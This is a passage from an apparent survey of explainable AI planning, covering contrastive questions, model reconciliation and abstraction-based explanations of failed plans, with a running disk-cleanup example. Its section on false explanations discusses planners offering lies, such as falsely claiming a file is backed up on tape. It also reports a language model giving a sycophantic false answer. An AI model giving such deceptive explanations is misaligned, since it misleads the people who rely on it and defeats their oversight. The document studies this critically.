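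On the harder problems, many of the alternatives were better than the original plan, because the planner had not found the best plan in the time available and some constraints steered it away from unpromising parts of the search. Asking a "why not" question can therefore lead to a better plan as well as an explanation. With an optimal planner, an alternative can at best equal the original plan on the planner's own measure.

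For their second user study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse and to question its plan until they were satisfied. Ten saw comparisons with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the same kinds of plans side by side without highlighting.

| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
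| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

The study gives some evidence that people like highlighted comparisons. Both groups saw alternatives, so it does not show whether seeing one is better than seeing none. It also measured satisfaction rather than whether people could find a mistake in the plan.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Krarup and colleagues report a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of about 0.0000001. With 20 independent scores, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003. They probably counted each person's answers to several survey items as independent, although one person's answers tend to be similar.

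Several participants wanted more than a comparison. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Others wanted explanations in sentences or a picture of what the robots were doing.

### Explaining why the alternative costs more

In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues try to explain why the best plans for the original problem and the restricted one differ in quality. They simplify both problems until the best plan for each is equally good, or nearly so. The details they had to remove explain the difference. Each simplification must be an abstraction, meaning that every plan for the full problem is still a plan for the simplified one.

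In their example, a driver has to deliver meat to location B and cereal to location C, using either a refrigerated truck or an ordinary one. Driving from the depot takes 20 minutes to B and 10 minutes to C, and driving between B and C takes 15 minutes. Without refrigeration, the meat spoils after 22 minutes. The best plan uses the refrigerated truck, goes to C first and takes 25 minutes. If someone asks why the plan doesn't use the ordinary truck, the answer is that it would have to go to B first to deliver the meat in time, and the trip would take 35 minutes. If the meat did not spoil, either truck could finish in 25 minutes, so spoilage explains the ten-minute difference.

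We can do the same for the disk. If the goal were to bring use below 92 instead of 90, deleting the log would be enough, so a plan that kept the thesis would also take only one action. Keeping the thesis takes an extra action because the log is slightly too small. This explanation is correct in the model, but it might make deleting the thesis seem more reasonable than it is. It leaves open whether the planner should be judging plans by their number of actions.

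Another way to explain a choice is to show which changes would make no difference. Mark Keane describes such "even if" explanations in his keynote abstract for ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), a workshop on explainable planning. A bank that has refused someone a $5,000 loan might tell them it would have refused even $100. The applicant learns that the amount was not the reason, but now wants to know what was. In the disk example, the planner would delete the thesis even if it took up 6 units instead of 8, since deleting it would bring disk use down to 89. The owner could then ask whether anything besides size and the number of actions affects the choice.

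### What every alternative must give up

Comparing two plans also doesn't show which features of the alternative are unavoidable. When the owner sees that the alternative deletes both the log and the cache, she cannot tell whether every plan that keeps the thesis must delete both, or whether the planner just happened to return one that does.

Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues developed a method that answers this by finding dependencies between properties of plans. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, illustrate it with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so no plan can include both. The method looks for two kinds of set:

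- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although for every smaller subset there is a plan that does. In the example, this is cooking and the match.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the person could give up to make all the others achievable, with no unnecessary sacrifice. In the example, the parent can give up either cooking or the match.

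Each correction set contains at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset, and removing any goal from the correction set would leave some conflict unresolved.

Suppose use of the disk must fall below 90 and someone lists four desirable properties: keeping the thesis, keeping the log, keeping the cache and taking only one action. Keeping the thesis conflicts with each of the other three, and there are no other minimal conflicts. The owner must therefore either give up the thesis or delete both the log and the cache, taking at least two actions.

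This statement is stronger than a comparison of two plans because it covers every plan in the model. It also shows the owner the whole choice without making her guess which questions to ask. But the thesis appears in it only because someone listed keeping it as a property. The number of minimal conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of properties, and ten properties can have as many as 252. And if the log is open, it is wrong to say that the owner can keep the thesis by giving up the other three properties, because the result would be 92.

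Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a related tool, Crosscheck, for scheduling the activities of the Mars 2020 rover, Perseverance. When the scheduler leaves out an activity, Crosscheck shows which constraints prevented it and suggests which ones to relax. People can often see from the schedule that an activity is at an unsuitable time and work out which constraint is missing, but it is harder to tell why an activity was left out.

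### Language models as explainers

People generally want explanations in ordinary language, which language models are good at producing. But *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that researchers who combined language models with planners have mostly used the models to help find a plan. For example, a language model might translate a request into a formal goal or guide the search.

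A language model can also explain a finished plan, but its explanation may not be the real reason for the planner's choice. In an example from *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a language model was asked why a university degree plan did not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, and it gave a false answer. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to avoid contradicting the user. This single example does not show how often such errors happen.

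In the disk example, a false explanation could be harmful. If a user asks why the plan deletes the thesis, a language model might answer that there is probably a backup. That would be a sensible reason for a person to delete the file, but backups played no part in the planner's search. The answer would hide the fact that the planner's objective gave no weight to keeping the thesis, which a simple comparison of the two plans would have shown.

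One way to reduce this risk is to compute the explanation first and use the language model only to word it. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) does this for pairs of plans. In its example, a program works out that one plan has 12 tasks, takes 28.20 units of time and has a cost of 0, while the other has 18 tasks, takes 40.35 units and has a cost of 3. The program puts these facts into stiff, repetitive sentences, which a language model then rewrites.

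In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, one language model identifies the type of question and another translates its subject into a formal goal. A conventional program then finds the conflicts, and a language model puts the result into words. If the current plan includes the sports match and the parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the program finds that the match conflicts with cooking dinner. The language model can then answer, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

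In a pilot study, people without training in planning often struggled to think of questions and asked only a few kinds, so the researchers added a language model that suggests questions. In the disk example, a suggestion such as "What would it take to keep the thesis?" could help an administrator who had not noticed that the file was important.

Translation can still introduce errors. A language model might translate "Why delete the thesis rather than the log?" into a request to delete the log first, without adding that the thesis must stay. The planner could then correctly answer a question the owner did not mean to ask. Showing her the constraint in plain words before running the planner would let her catch the error.

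Restricting a language model to rewording the planner's output can also exclude useful information. For example, the disk model omits the fact that programs often keep their logs open. The language model may have learned this from its training data, but it can't include it if it can only repeat what the planner computed. It could instead flag separately that a log may still be open, so that the administrator can check before approving the plan.

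## Explaining a plan by correcting a person's model

People often question a plan because they are wrong about some fact. Suppose the goal now requires the thesis to stay on the disk, so the planner returns "delete the log, then the cache". An administrator asks why the plan doesn't delete only the log. She thinks the log takes up 7 units, so she expects deleting it to bring disk use from 95 to 88. The planner could compute her alternative and show that it fails, but she would see the reason sooner if someone told her that the log takes up only 4 units.

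*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to find such corrections. It assumes that a person judges a plan using their own model of the task, which may differ from the planner's in the initial state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. A plan is puzzling if it is optimal in the planner's model but not in the person's. The explanation is a set of corrections, all taken from the planner's model, that makes the plan optimal in the person's model too. Model reconciliation changes what the person believes about the planner's problem, whereas the contrastive questions that Krarup and colleagues studied add constraints to the problem itself.

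### The smallest sufficient set of corrections

Let H be the person's model and D the set of differences between H and the planner's model. For any set of corrections E chosen from D, let H + E be the person's model after those corrections. E is a complete explanation of a plan π if

cost of π in H + E = lowest cost of any plan in H + E.

A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few corrections as possible.

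The administrator's model differs from the planner's in three ways:

- **Log size:** She thinks the log takes up 7 units, but it takes up 4.
- **Cache:** She doesn't know that a program will rebuild the cache at the next login.
- **Records:** She doesn't know that the system records every deletion.

In the planner's model, the facts about the cache and the records are extra effects of the deletions. Apart from the thesis, the goal covers only how much disk space is in use when the plan ends, and these effects don't change that.

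Three differences give eight possible sets of corrections, including the empty set. In the four that leave the log's size uncorrected, deleting the log alone seems to be enough, so a plan with two actions is not optimal. In the other four, neither deletion is enough by itself, so the plan needs both. The smallest of these four sets contains only the log's size, so the explanation is "the log takes up 4 units, not 7".

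Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler kinds of explanation. A model patch lists every difference between the models. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan. Here, both would include all three differences, two of which don't help answer the question. A plan patch can also omit a difference that matters. If the administrator wrongly believed that emptying the recycle bin would free 10 units, she would still expect a one-action plan, but the plan patch would not correct this belief because the planner's plan doesn't empty the bin.

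### Explanations that survive later corrections

Learning another true fact can make a plan puzzling again. In an example from the same paper, a robot called Fetch may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The person watching doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm (the arm rule), that it requires a lowered torso (the torso rule), or that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect).

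| Corrections | What the person thinks the robot should do before driving | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| Arm rule | Tuck | Yes |
| Torso rule | Lower the torso | No |
| Tuck effect | Nothing | No |
| Arm rule, torso rule | Tuck and lower the torso | No |
| Arm rule, tuck effect | Tuck | Yes |
| Torso rule, tuck effect | Tuck or lower the torso | Yes |
| All three | Tuck | Yes |

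The minimally complete explanation is the arm rule alone. But if the person later learns the torso rule, they will think the robot should also have lowered its torso as a separate step.

An explanation is monotonic if the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences someone corrects later. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest such explanation. For the robot, it must include the tuck effect and either of the two rules. The paper gives the version with the torso rule, which doesn't contain the minimally complete explanation. In the disk example, correcting the log's size is already monotonic, because the facts about the cache and the records don't change how many deletions the plan needs.

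### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first. For each corrected model, it runs a planner to check whether any plan is better than the one being explained. It saves time by first trying corrections that concern actions in the plan being explained or in the best plan for the current model.

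The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the planner's model and puts the person's mistakes back. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that can stay without any combination of them making the plan suboptimal, and the explanation corrects the rest. In the disk example, putting back the wrong log size makes the plan suboptimal, so the program can skip every set that includes that mistake. In some block-stacking problems with ten differences, skipping sets cut the number of models examined from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

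Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from standard planning problems to create the person's model. With ten differences between the two models, the block-stacking problems needed two or three corrections for a complete explanation and three to five for a monotonic one. Finding a complete explanation took between 12 seconds and about two minutes, and a monotonic one took between 5 and 18 minutes. In a separate test, increasing the number of differences from three to ten raised the search time on one problem from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

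A faster version replaced the check for better plans with simpler tests, such as whether every action contributes to the plan. It usually found explanations of the right size. But on two delivery problems it returned three corrections when the smallest complete explanation had five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

The long running times have a theoretical reason. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) that deciding whether a small enough explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class have two layers of search. Here, the program has to choose corrections and, for each choice, establish that no lower-cost plan exists.

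*Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) notes that most model reconciliation methods still rely on blind breadth-first search. It translates the task into two forms that existing planners can solve. In one, a "leader" chooses the corrections and a "follower" checks whether they work. The other uses actions with several possible outcomes to test whether a shorter plan exists. Preliminary results favoured the leader-and-follower version.

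Another approach is to relax the definition. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need to refer to optimal plans. It deals with systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, for which no program can always find an optimal plan. An explanation could show only that the plan works, but this would not tell the administrator why she can't delete just the log.

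### Uncertain beliefs and the cost of a correction

Counting corrections treats them all as equally easy to accept. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that people value them differently even when they are formally equivalent. People are also somewhat uncertain about many of their beliefs.

Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues address both points in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2025). Their models contain facts with probabilities and rules that connect them, and the program searches for the lowest-cost set of changes that would lead the person to the system's conclusion. To estimate the costs, they recruited 128 people and kept the data from 100. Participants saw pairs of explanations for an AI system's delivery decisions in a warehouse and chose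 the clearer one. Adding a fact had the lowest estimated cost (0.87), followed by changing a probability (0.98), adding a rule (1.02) and deleting a rule (1.15). The differences are modest, and the study measured which explanations people preferred, not how well they understood them.

A program can find an explanation for why something is true more easily than for why it is false. In the paper's example, either rain or a sprinkler makes the ground wet. The program can convince someone that the ground is wet by giving one likely cause, but to convince them that it is dry, it has to address every cause. On the largest problems, with 1,000 facts and 500 rules, the improved search took less than 0.4 seconds on average when the person had to accept a conclusion. When the person had to give one up, only a version that might not find the best explanation usually finished within ten minutes.

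### How people use the corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies for *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, using a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first, 22 people played a robot inside a damaged building. They had an accurate map and explained 12 plans to a teammate by correcting the teammate's faulty map. Twelve participants had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

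Participants were asked for map corrections, so the study doesn't show that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted. Many added written notes, and they were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. But the study had no group without access to explanations, and every plan worked, so it couldn't show whether explanations help people catch a faulty plan.

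Some of the robot's plans in this study were optimal on the commander's map. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they could not easily find the best route themselves. These plans needed no corrections, but they had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. A planner therefore can't always avoid explanations by doing what people expect. On the disk, the plan the administrator expects would not reach the goal.

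*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) studied how to present the corrections. The researchers gave 200 people, recruited online, a deliberately faulty version of a delivery problem with trucks and planes. Some participants had the wrong starting location for the package, and others didn't know that planes could fly only between hubs. The analysis covered the 170 people who made a valid plan for the faulty problem and passed the attention checks. These participants then received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions about it and tried to correct their plan. One group read the explanation as text, and the other also saw a diagram of the plan's actions and a map of the vehicles and package, with the errors highlighted.

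| | Visual display | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 83 |
| Average number of correct answers, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Participants who corrected their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% |

The difference in correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the difference in corrected plans was not (p = 0.303). Kumar and colleagues expect the second difference to be significant in a larger study, which assumes that the difference is real. The gap in corrected plans was larger among participants with a computer science background, of whom 80.0% in the visual group and 58.5% in the text group corrected their plan. That comparison involved only 71 people, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

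### Mistakes that the models share

In all of these studies, the planner's model was correct by design. Model reconciliation still assumes the planner's model is correct when it is used outside a study. If neither the planner's model nor the administrator's includes the fact that a program has the log open, reconciliation finds no difference to correct, so she accepts the plan and disk use falls only to 92%.

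The result is worse if the administrator knows that the log is open and the planner doesn't. In her model, the plan fails because deleting the log frees nothing. The method would treat her knowledge as a mistake and include in the explanation the false claim that deleting the log frees 4 units. If she believed this, the plan would become optimal in her model and the explanation would count as complete.

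Even a correct explanation can leave out what matters most. When the cache comes back at the next login, disk use will rise from 88 to 91 and the disk will be too full again. The administrator would surely want to know this, but both the minimally complete and the minimally monotonic explanation omit it, because the goal covers disk use only at the end of the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues consider the ability to withhold information useful, as when doctors tell patients less than they would tell other doctors. That is reasonable when the omitted facts don't matter to the listener, but the method chooses facts by their effect on the planner's objective, and the listener may care about something else.

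### Letting the person correct the planner

Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could respond to an explanation by negotiating, which might change the planner's model instead of the person's. The program could then present each difference as a disagreement to settle. The administrator can check the log's size in a file listing, and could check whether the log is open by looking at a list of running programs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses a similar situation, where a robot and the person it helps disagree about the state of the world.

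Model reconciliation could also reveal an incomplete goal. Suppose nobody has told the planner to keep the thesis, and the plan deletes it. The thesis's owner assumes that the goal includes keeping it, so model reconciliation would produce the correction "the goal does not include keeping the thesis". She would have no reason to stop wanting to keep the thesis, but she would know exactly what to add to the goal.

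The program can find this difference only if it knows what the owner assumes. If it copied the planner's goal into its model of the owner, it would find no disagreement about the thesis. Chakraborti and colleagues suppose that the program already has her model in the planner's notation, and acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn the model. Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching participants a faulty model and keeping only those who could plan with it. Other researchers let the program consider several models the person might have.

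### When a wrong model leads to a wrong goal

A mistaken belief can affect the goal itself, because people often write goals with particular behaviour in mind. Suppose the administrator thinks the log takes up 7 units and the thesis only 3. In her model, the only one-action plan is to delete the log. She might therefore ask for disk use below 90 with as few deletions as possible, without thinking to protect the thesis. The planner has the correct sizes and deletes the thesis.

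*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formalises this situation for reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour numerically. A person's expectations are limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering a dangerous one. The person considers a reward function good enough if every behaviour they think it could produce meets those expectations in their own model. The reward function is misspecified if some optimal behaviour in the agent's model violates one of them.

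Mechergui and Sreedharan's example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and a supervisor who has mixed them up. Any reward function that seems right to the supervisor makes the agent press the wrong switch. They use this to prove that there may be no reward function that a person would accept and that also produces the desired result. The proof depends on rewarding the press of a switch, since the agent can do nothing more once it reaches either final state. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state instead, the agent would still press the right switch. But people may not write such a reward if they leave out outcomes they believe are impossible or certain.

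The proposed method works backwards from the reward to the expectations:

1. It uses the person's model to find the states that no optimal behaviour would visit. The person may want the agent to avoid these.
2. It finds the states that every optimal behaviour would visit, which may be what the person wants.
3. It looks for behaviour in the agent's model that avoids all the states from step 1 and visits all those from step 2.
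4. If there is none, it asks the person about states that stand in the way and tries again.

Applied to files instead of whole states, the method would find that the administrator's expected plan keeps both the thesis and the cache. The planner can't get below 90 without deleting one of them, so it would ask her about one or the other. If it asked about the thesis first, she would tell it to keep the file. It would then ask about the cache, be told that the cache can be deleted, and return the plan that deletes the log and the cache.

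Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, where the simulated person had false beliefs about obstacles, doors or paths. The method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of grid, and averaged less than four minutes even on the slowest problems. A simplified version of an earlier method, which had no way to question the person, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method violated none, but the program had the person's exact model and received correct answers automatically. A real person with false beliefs might answer some questions wrongly.

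### False explanations

Requiring every correction to agree with the planner's model also rules out lies. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a planner could offer explanations that are false according to its own model. Suppose the plan deletes the thesis, and the owner insists that every document must remain on the disk or on tape. The false correction "the thesis is already on tape" would make the plan acceptable to her. The true correction, "the goal does not protect the thesis", is just as short, so a program that only minimised the number of corrections might choose either, and in other cases a false explanation may be shorter than the true one.

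Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine such lies formally in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), they use a thought experiment to study how people view deception within a team, and discuss its ethics by comparing it with deception between doctors and patients. Research on the subject continues, with Sheng, Bercher and Sreedharan's *How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?* appearing at ICAPS's 2026 workshop on explainable planning.

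Kumar and colleagues argue that explanations should always be true according to the system's own model, though they accept that omissions may still lead people to wrong conclusions. A separate program could enforce their rule by looking up each correction in the planner's model. It would reject the claim about the tape. But it would accept the claim that deleting the open log frees 4 units, because the planner's model contains the same mistake. It would also accept the explanation that leaves out the rebuilt cache, since everything in that explanation is true.

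## Summarising a failed subtree by abstraction

The explanations described so far start from a plan the planner has found. When a search fails, there is only a tree of failed attempts to explain.

Suppose the thesis, the log and the cache must all stay on the disk, and the planner may delete only 20 small files of 0.25 units each. The goal is still to reduce disk use from 95 to below 90. The planner reports that no plan exists, and an administrator asks why. Even a search that merges paths has to consider 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of deleted files. Without merging, the tree has about 6.6 quintillion nodes. But the administrator only needs to know that deleting all 20 files would free 5 units, and the goal requires freeing more than 5.

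The same sentence would help the thesis's owner if the planner were allowed to delete her thesis and did so. When she asks why the planner didn't keep it, she is asking about the subtree of plans that keep the thesis. Every branch of that subtree fails because deleting the small files frees too little space.

### What a summary has to do

A good summary of a failed subtree is true of every branch it covers, short, and written in words the reader knows. It also answers the reader's foil. It is easy to write a summary that meets only some of these requirements:

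| Summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| The planner tried 1,048,576 sets of files and none worked | Gives no reason that the administrator can check |
| Deleting files 1, 2 and 3 leaves 94.25 units in use | Covers only one set of files |
| No file is large enough | Does not rule out deleting several files |
| Σ sᵢxᵢ ≤ 5 for all x ∈ {0, 1}²⁰ | Uses notation the administrator may not know |
| All 20 files together free 5 units, and the goal requires more than 5 | None |

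If the administrator's foil is to delete the five oldest files, the last summary is enough to answer her question, because those five are among the 20. To understand why the planner doesn't compress the log, she needs to be told that the model has no action for compressing files, which the summary leaves out.

### Why failure in a simpler model is conclusive

One way to shorten an explanation without making it false is to simplify the model and show that the simplified problem has no solution either. Let h(s) be the simplified state that stands for the full state s. Several full states may share one simplified state. The simplified model is an abstraction of the full one if it meets three conditions:

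- It starts in h(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state of the full model.
- Whenever an action leads from s to t in the full model, some action leads from h(s) to h(t) in the simplified one.
- Whenever s meets the full goal, h(s) meets the simplified goal.

Suppose the full model has a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The simplified model starts in h(s₀), has an action leading from each h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁), and meets its goal in h(sₙ), so it has a plan too. Therefore, if the simplified model has no plan, the full model has none. The same proof applies to a subtree if we let s₀ be the state at its root.

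The guarantee works in only one direction, because the simplified model may allow steps that the full model forbids. A model that ignored file sizes and treated any deletion as enough would have a one-action plan that would fail in the full model.

For the 20 small files, h can keep just the number of files left and the disk use. Each deletion lowers the number of files by one and disk use by 0.25 units, whichever file it removes. The 1,048,576 states therefore become 21, from 20 files and 95 units to no files and 90 units, and disk use never falls below 90 units.

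Other simplifications would not work here. Suppose we drop only the fact that file 1 is present. The action "delete file 1" then has no precondition, so the planner can repeat it. After 21 repetitions disk use is 89.75, so the simplified model has a plan and cannot be used to explain the failure. The same happens if we drop the corresponding fact for any other file.

The proof also shows which modelling errors would undermine the summary. Missing preconditions would not, although they can make a plan fail when it is carried out. If they are the model's only errors, the model allows everything that is possible on the real disk and more, so the planner's failure still proves that no real plan exists. For example, if a program has one of the small files open, deleting that file frees nothing, which makes the goal even harder to reach.

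Adding a missing action can make the goal reachable. If the administrator could compress the log from 4 units to 2, for example, she could free 7 units in total, which is enough. She may be more likely to think of compression if she knows that the planner is relying on the 20 small files than if she hears only that no plan exists.

### Finding the least detail that refutes a foil

People need different amounts of detail. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a rover that returns to its base to recharge before it collects a rock sample. Someone who knows nothing about the battery may ask why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The answer is that sampling requires the battery to be above 75%. An engineer who suggests charging from the solar panels on the way needs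 to know that they are not active.

The method assumes that the person's model is an abstraction of the planner's, made by dropping facts from the states, actions and goal. It arranges the possible models in a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and one more fact dropped at each step up. If the person might be unaware of any of five facts, there are up to 32 models.

The person could have any of these models, but presumably has one in which the foil works. The program therefore starts from the simplest such models and adds facts until the foil fails. The one-sided guarantee means that the foil must then also fail when the person adds the same facts to their own model, even if that model is more detailed.

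A fact refutes a foil if the foil requires that fact at a point where it is false. Refuting a single foil is easy because one such fact is enough. Finding the set of facts with the lowest total weight that refutes several foils is harder. Sreedharan and colleagues show that deciding whether a given number of facts is enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their faster, greedy method repeatedly adds the fact with the lowest weight per newly refuted foil.

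The greedy method can choose more facts than necessary. Suppose there are six foils and three facts of equal weight. Fact A refutes foils 1, 2 and 3, fact B refutes 4, 5 and 6, and fact C refutes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method chooses C first and then needs both A and B, although A and B would have been enough.

In this example, the cost of the greedy explanation is 1.5 times the lowest possible cost. The paper gives the limit as ln k times the lowest cost, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact refutes. Here k is 4 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so that limit is slightly too low. The standard limit for this kind of greedy method is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the lowest cost, which is about 2.08 times for k = 4.

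The researchers tested the method on 30 problems in each of five standard domains. Refuting four foils took about two facts on average. In the satellite domain, the greedy method cut the search time for four foils by about 68% and raised the explanation's cost by only 1.4%. With a single foil, the greedy method could be slower than an exhaustive search, taking 19 seconds instead of 8 in the rover domain.

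They also asked 28 students to play a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The students didn't know the rules and got an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. Half saw the full model and half saw a simplified one. The group with simplified explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported lower mental workload. The paper reports no statistical tests, and with 14 people in each group, the difference in times could be due to chance.

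### Naming a subgoal that no plan can reach

The administrator who asks why no plan exists has not proposed a foil. Even in a simplified model, she may not see why every plan fails. In *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) explain the failure by identifying a subgoal that every plan must achieve but none can.

In their example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, but rough ground blocks the way to the rock. Mission control doesn't know about the rough ground. The method has three steps:

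1. **Choose the level of detail.** The program looks for the cheapest set of facts that makes the problem unsolvable when added to the simplest models the person might have. In the example, these facts describe which paths the rover can cross.
2. **Find the necessary subgoals.** The program moves to a simpler model that does have plans, such as one in which the rover can cross every path. It looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point. Reaching the rock is a landmark.
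3. **Find the first failure.** The program returns to the level of detail from step 1 and tests the landmarks in order. It reports the first one that the rover cannot reach after achieving the earlier ones.

The explanation is that the rover cannot reach the rock because it cannot cross certain paths. The program has to look for landmarks in a simpler model because the full problem is unsolvable and so has no plans to examine. These landmarks still apply to the full problem, since any plan that solved it would also work in the simpler model.

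We can apply the method to the disk if we extend it to numbers. In a simpler model that doesn't track which files have been deleted, the planner can keep deleting small files forever. Every plan in that model passes through 94.75, 94.5 and so on down to 90 and then 89.75. In the full model, 89.75 is the first of these values that the planner can't reach. The program could therefore report to the administrator that the goal requires a 21st deletion but there are only 20 files.

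The method also works if the person describes only part of the plan they expect, such as "collect the rock from here and the soil from there". The program adds this as a constraint and explains why no plan satisfies it. The same technique could explain a failed subtree by requiring the plan to begin with the actions that lead to it. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) studies a related idea for planning problems that combine separate actions with continuous change.

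Sreedharan and colleagues tested their method on five problems in each of eight domains, and it explained all 40 within the 100-minute limit. The table gives results for five domains. The cost of an explanation is roughly the number of places in the model where its facts appear.

| Domain | Average time | Cost of the explanation | Cost of explaining the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 19 seconds | 6 | 43.6 |
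| Rover | 4.4 minutes | 7.5 | 15.75 |
| Rover with too little energy | 34 minutes | 29.8 | 92.6 |
| Bottleneck | 8.4 minutes | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Purchasing with too few resources | 18 minutes | 842.8 | 881.2 |

Abstraction shortened some explanations a great deal, but in the last two domains the person would still have to learn almost the whole model. The problems in five of the eight domains, including the first two in the table, also suited the method because the researchers had made them unsolvable by forbidding a landmark, so there was always an unreachable subgoal to find.

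They also ran two user studies about a package delivery. In the first, 37 of 39 people chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal (with or without one example of a failed plan) over a list of several failed plans. In the second, about three-quarters of 60 people chose an explanation that named the subgoal over one that showed only a single failed plan. But two of the three options named the subgoal, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them two-thirds of the time. Both studies measured what people preferred rather than what they understood.

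### Actions with random outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, a policy may reach the goal only some of the time. A summary then has to support a claim such as "no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.3" or "no policy has an average cost below 60". *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) extends abstraction to such claims. In its simplified models, the probability of reaching the goal may be higher or the average cost lower than in the full model, but never the reverse. So if no policy meets the threshold in a simplified model, none does in the full model.

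They illustrate four kinds of simplification with a robot chef that cannot bake a cake because it has no whisk:

- **Drop facts.** Mixing produces batter with probability 0.5, batter with bubbles with probability 0.25, and no batter otherwise. If the model ignores bubbles, mixing produces batter with probability 0.75.
- **Remove chance.** Each possible outcome becomes a separate action, so the robot can simply choose to mix successfully.
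- **Replace the goal with a landmark.** Every way of baking the cake requires batter, so the explanation can stop at making the batter.
- **Remove irrelevant actions.** The robot can use an industrial mixer, but only in a cake factory, which it can't reach.

After all four simplifications, the robot still cannot make the batter, because mixing requires a whisk. The same approach works for the disk if each deletion has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Even if every deletion succeeds, the small files free only 5 units.

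The researchers tested the simplifications on 180 people, in six groups of 30. Participants read why a trip to an airport could not take less than an hour, then answered a question about how to speed it up. The analysis left out people who ran out of time or failed an attention check.

| | All four simplifications | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of explanation | 1,493 characters | 4,596 characters |
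| People in the analysis | 27 | 21 |
| Gave a correct answer | 22 (81%) | 18 (86%) |
| Average time for those who answered correctly | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| Found the explanation satisfying | 85% | 90% |

The simplified explanation clearly saved time (p = 0.0004). The paper also notes that fewer people answered correctly in the full-model group, but that group had fewer people left in the analysis, and a slightly larger share of them answered correctly. Of all 30 people in each group, 22 succeeded with the simplified explanation and 18 with the full one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

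Length wasn't the only thing that affected the time. An explanation that kept the irrelevant actions had 2,274 characters and took 370 seconds on average, while one that kept the extra facts had 3,211 characters and took 300 seconds.

Finding a simplification can take a program much longer than solving the original problem. In one air travel domain, the original problems took almost nine minutes to solve and the simplified ones took about a second, but finding the simplifications took more than three hours on average.

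### Cores, steps and certificates

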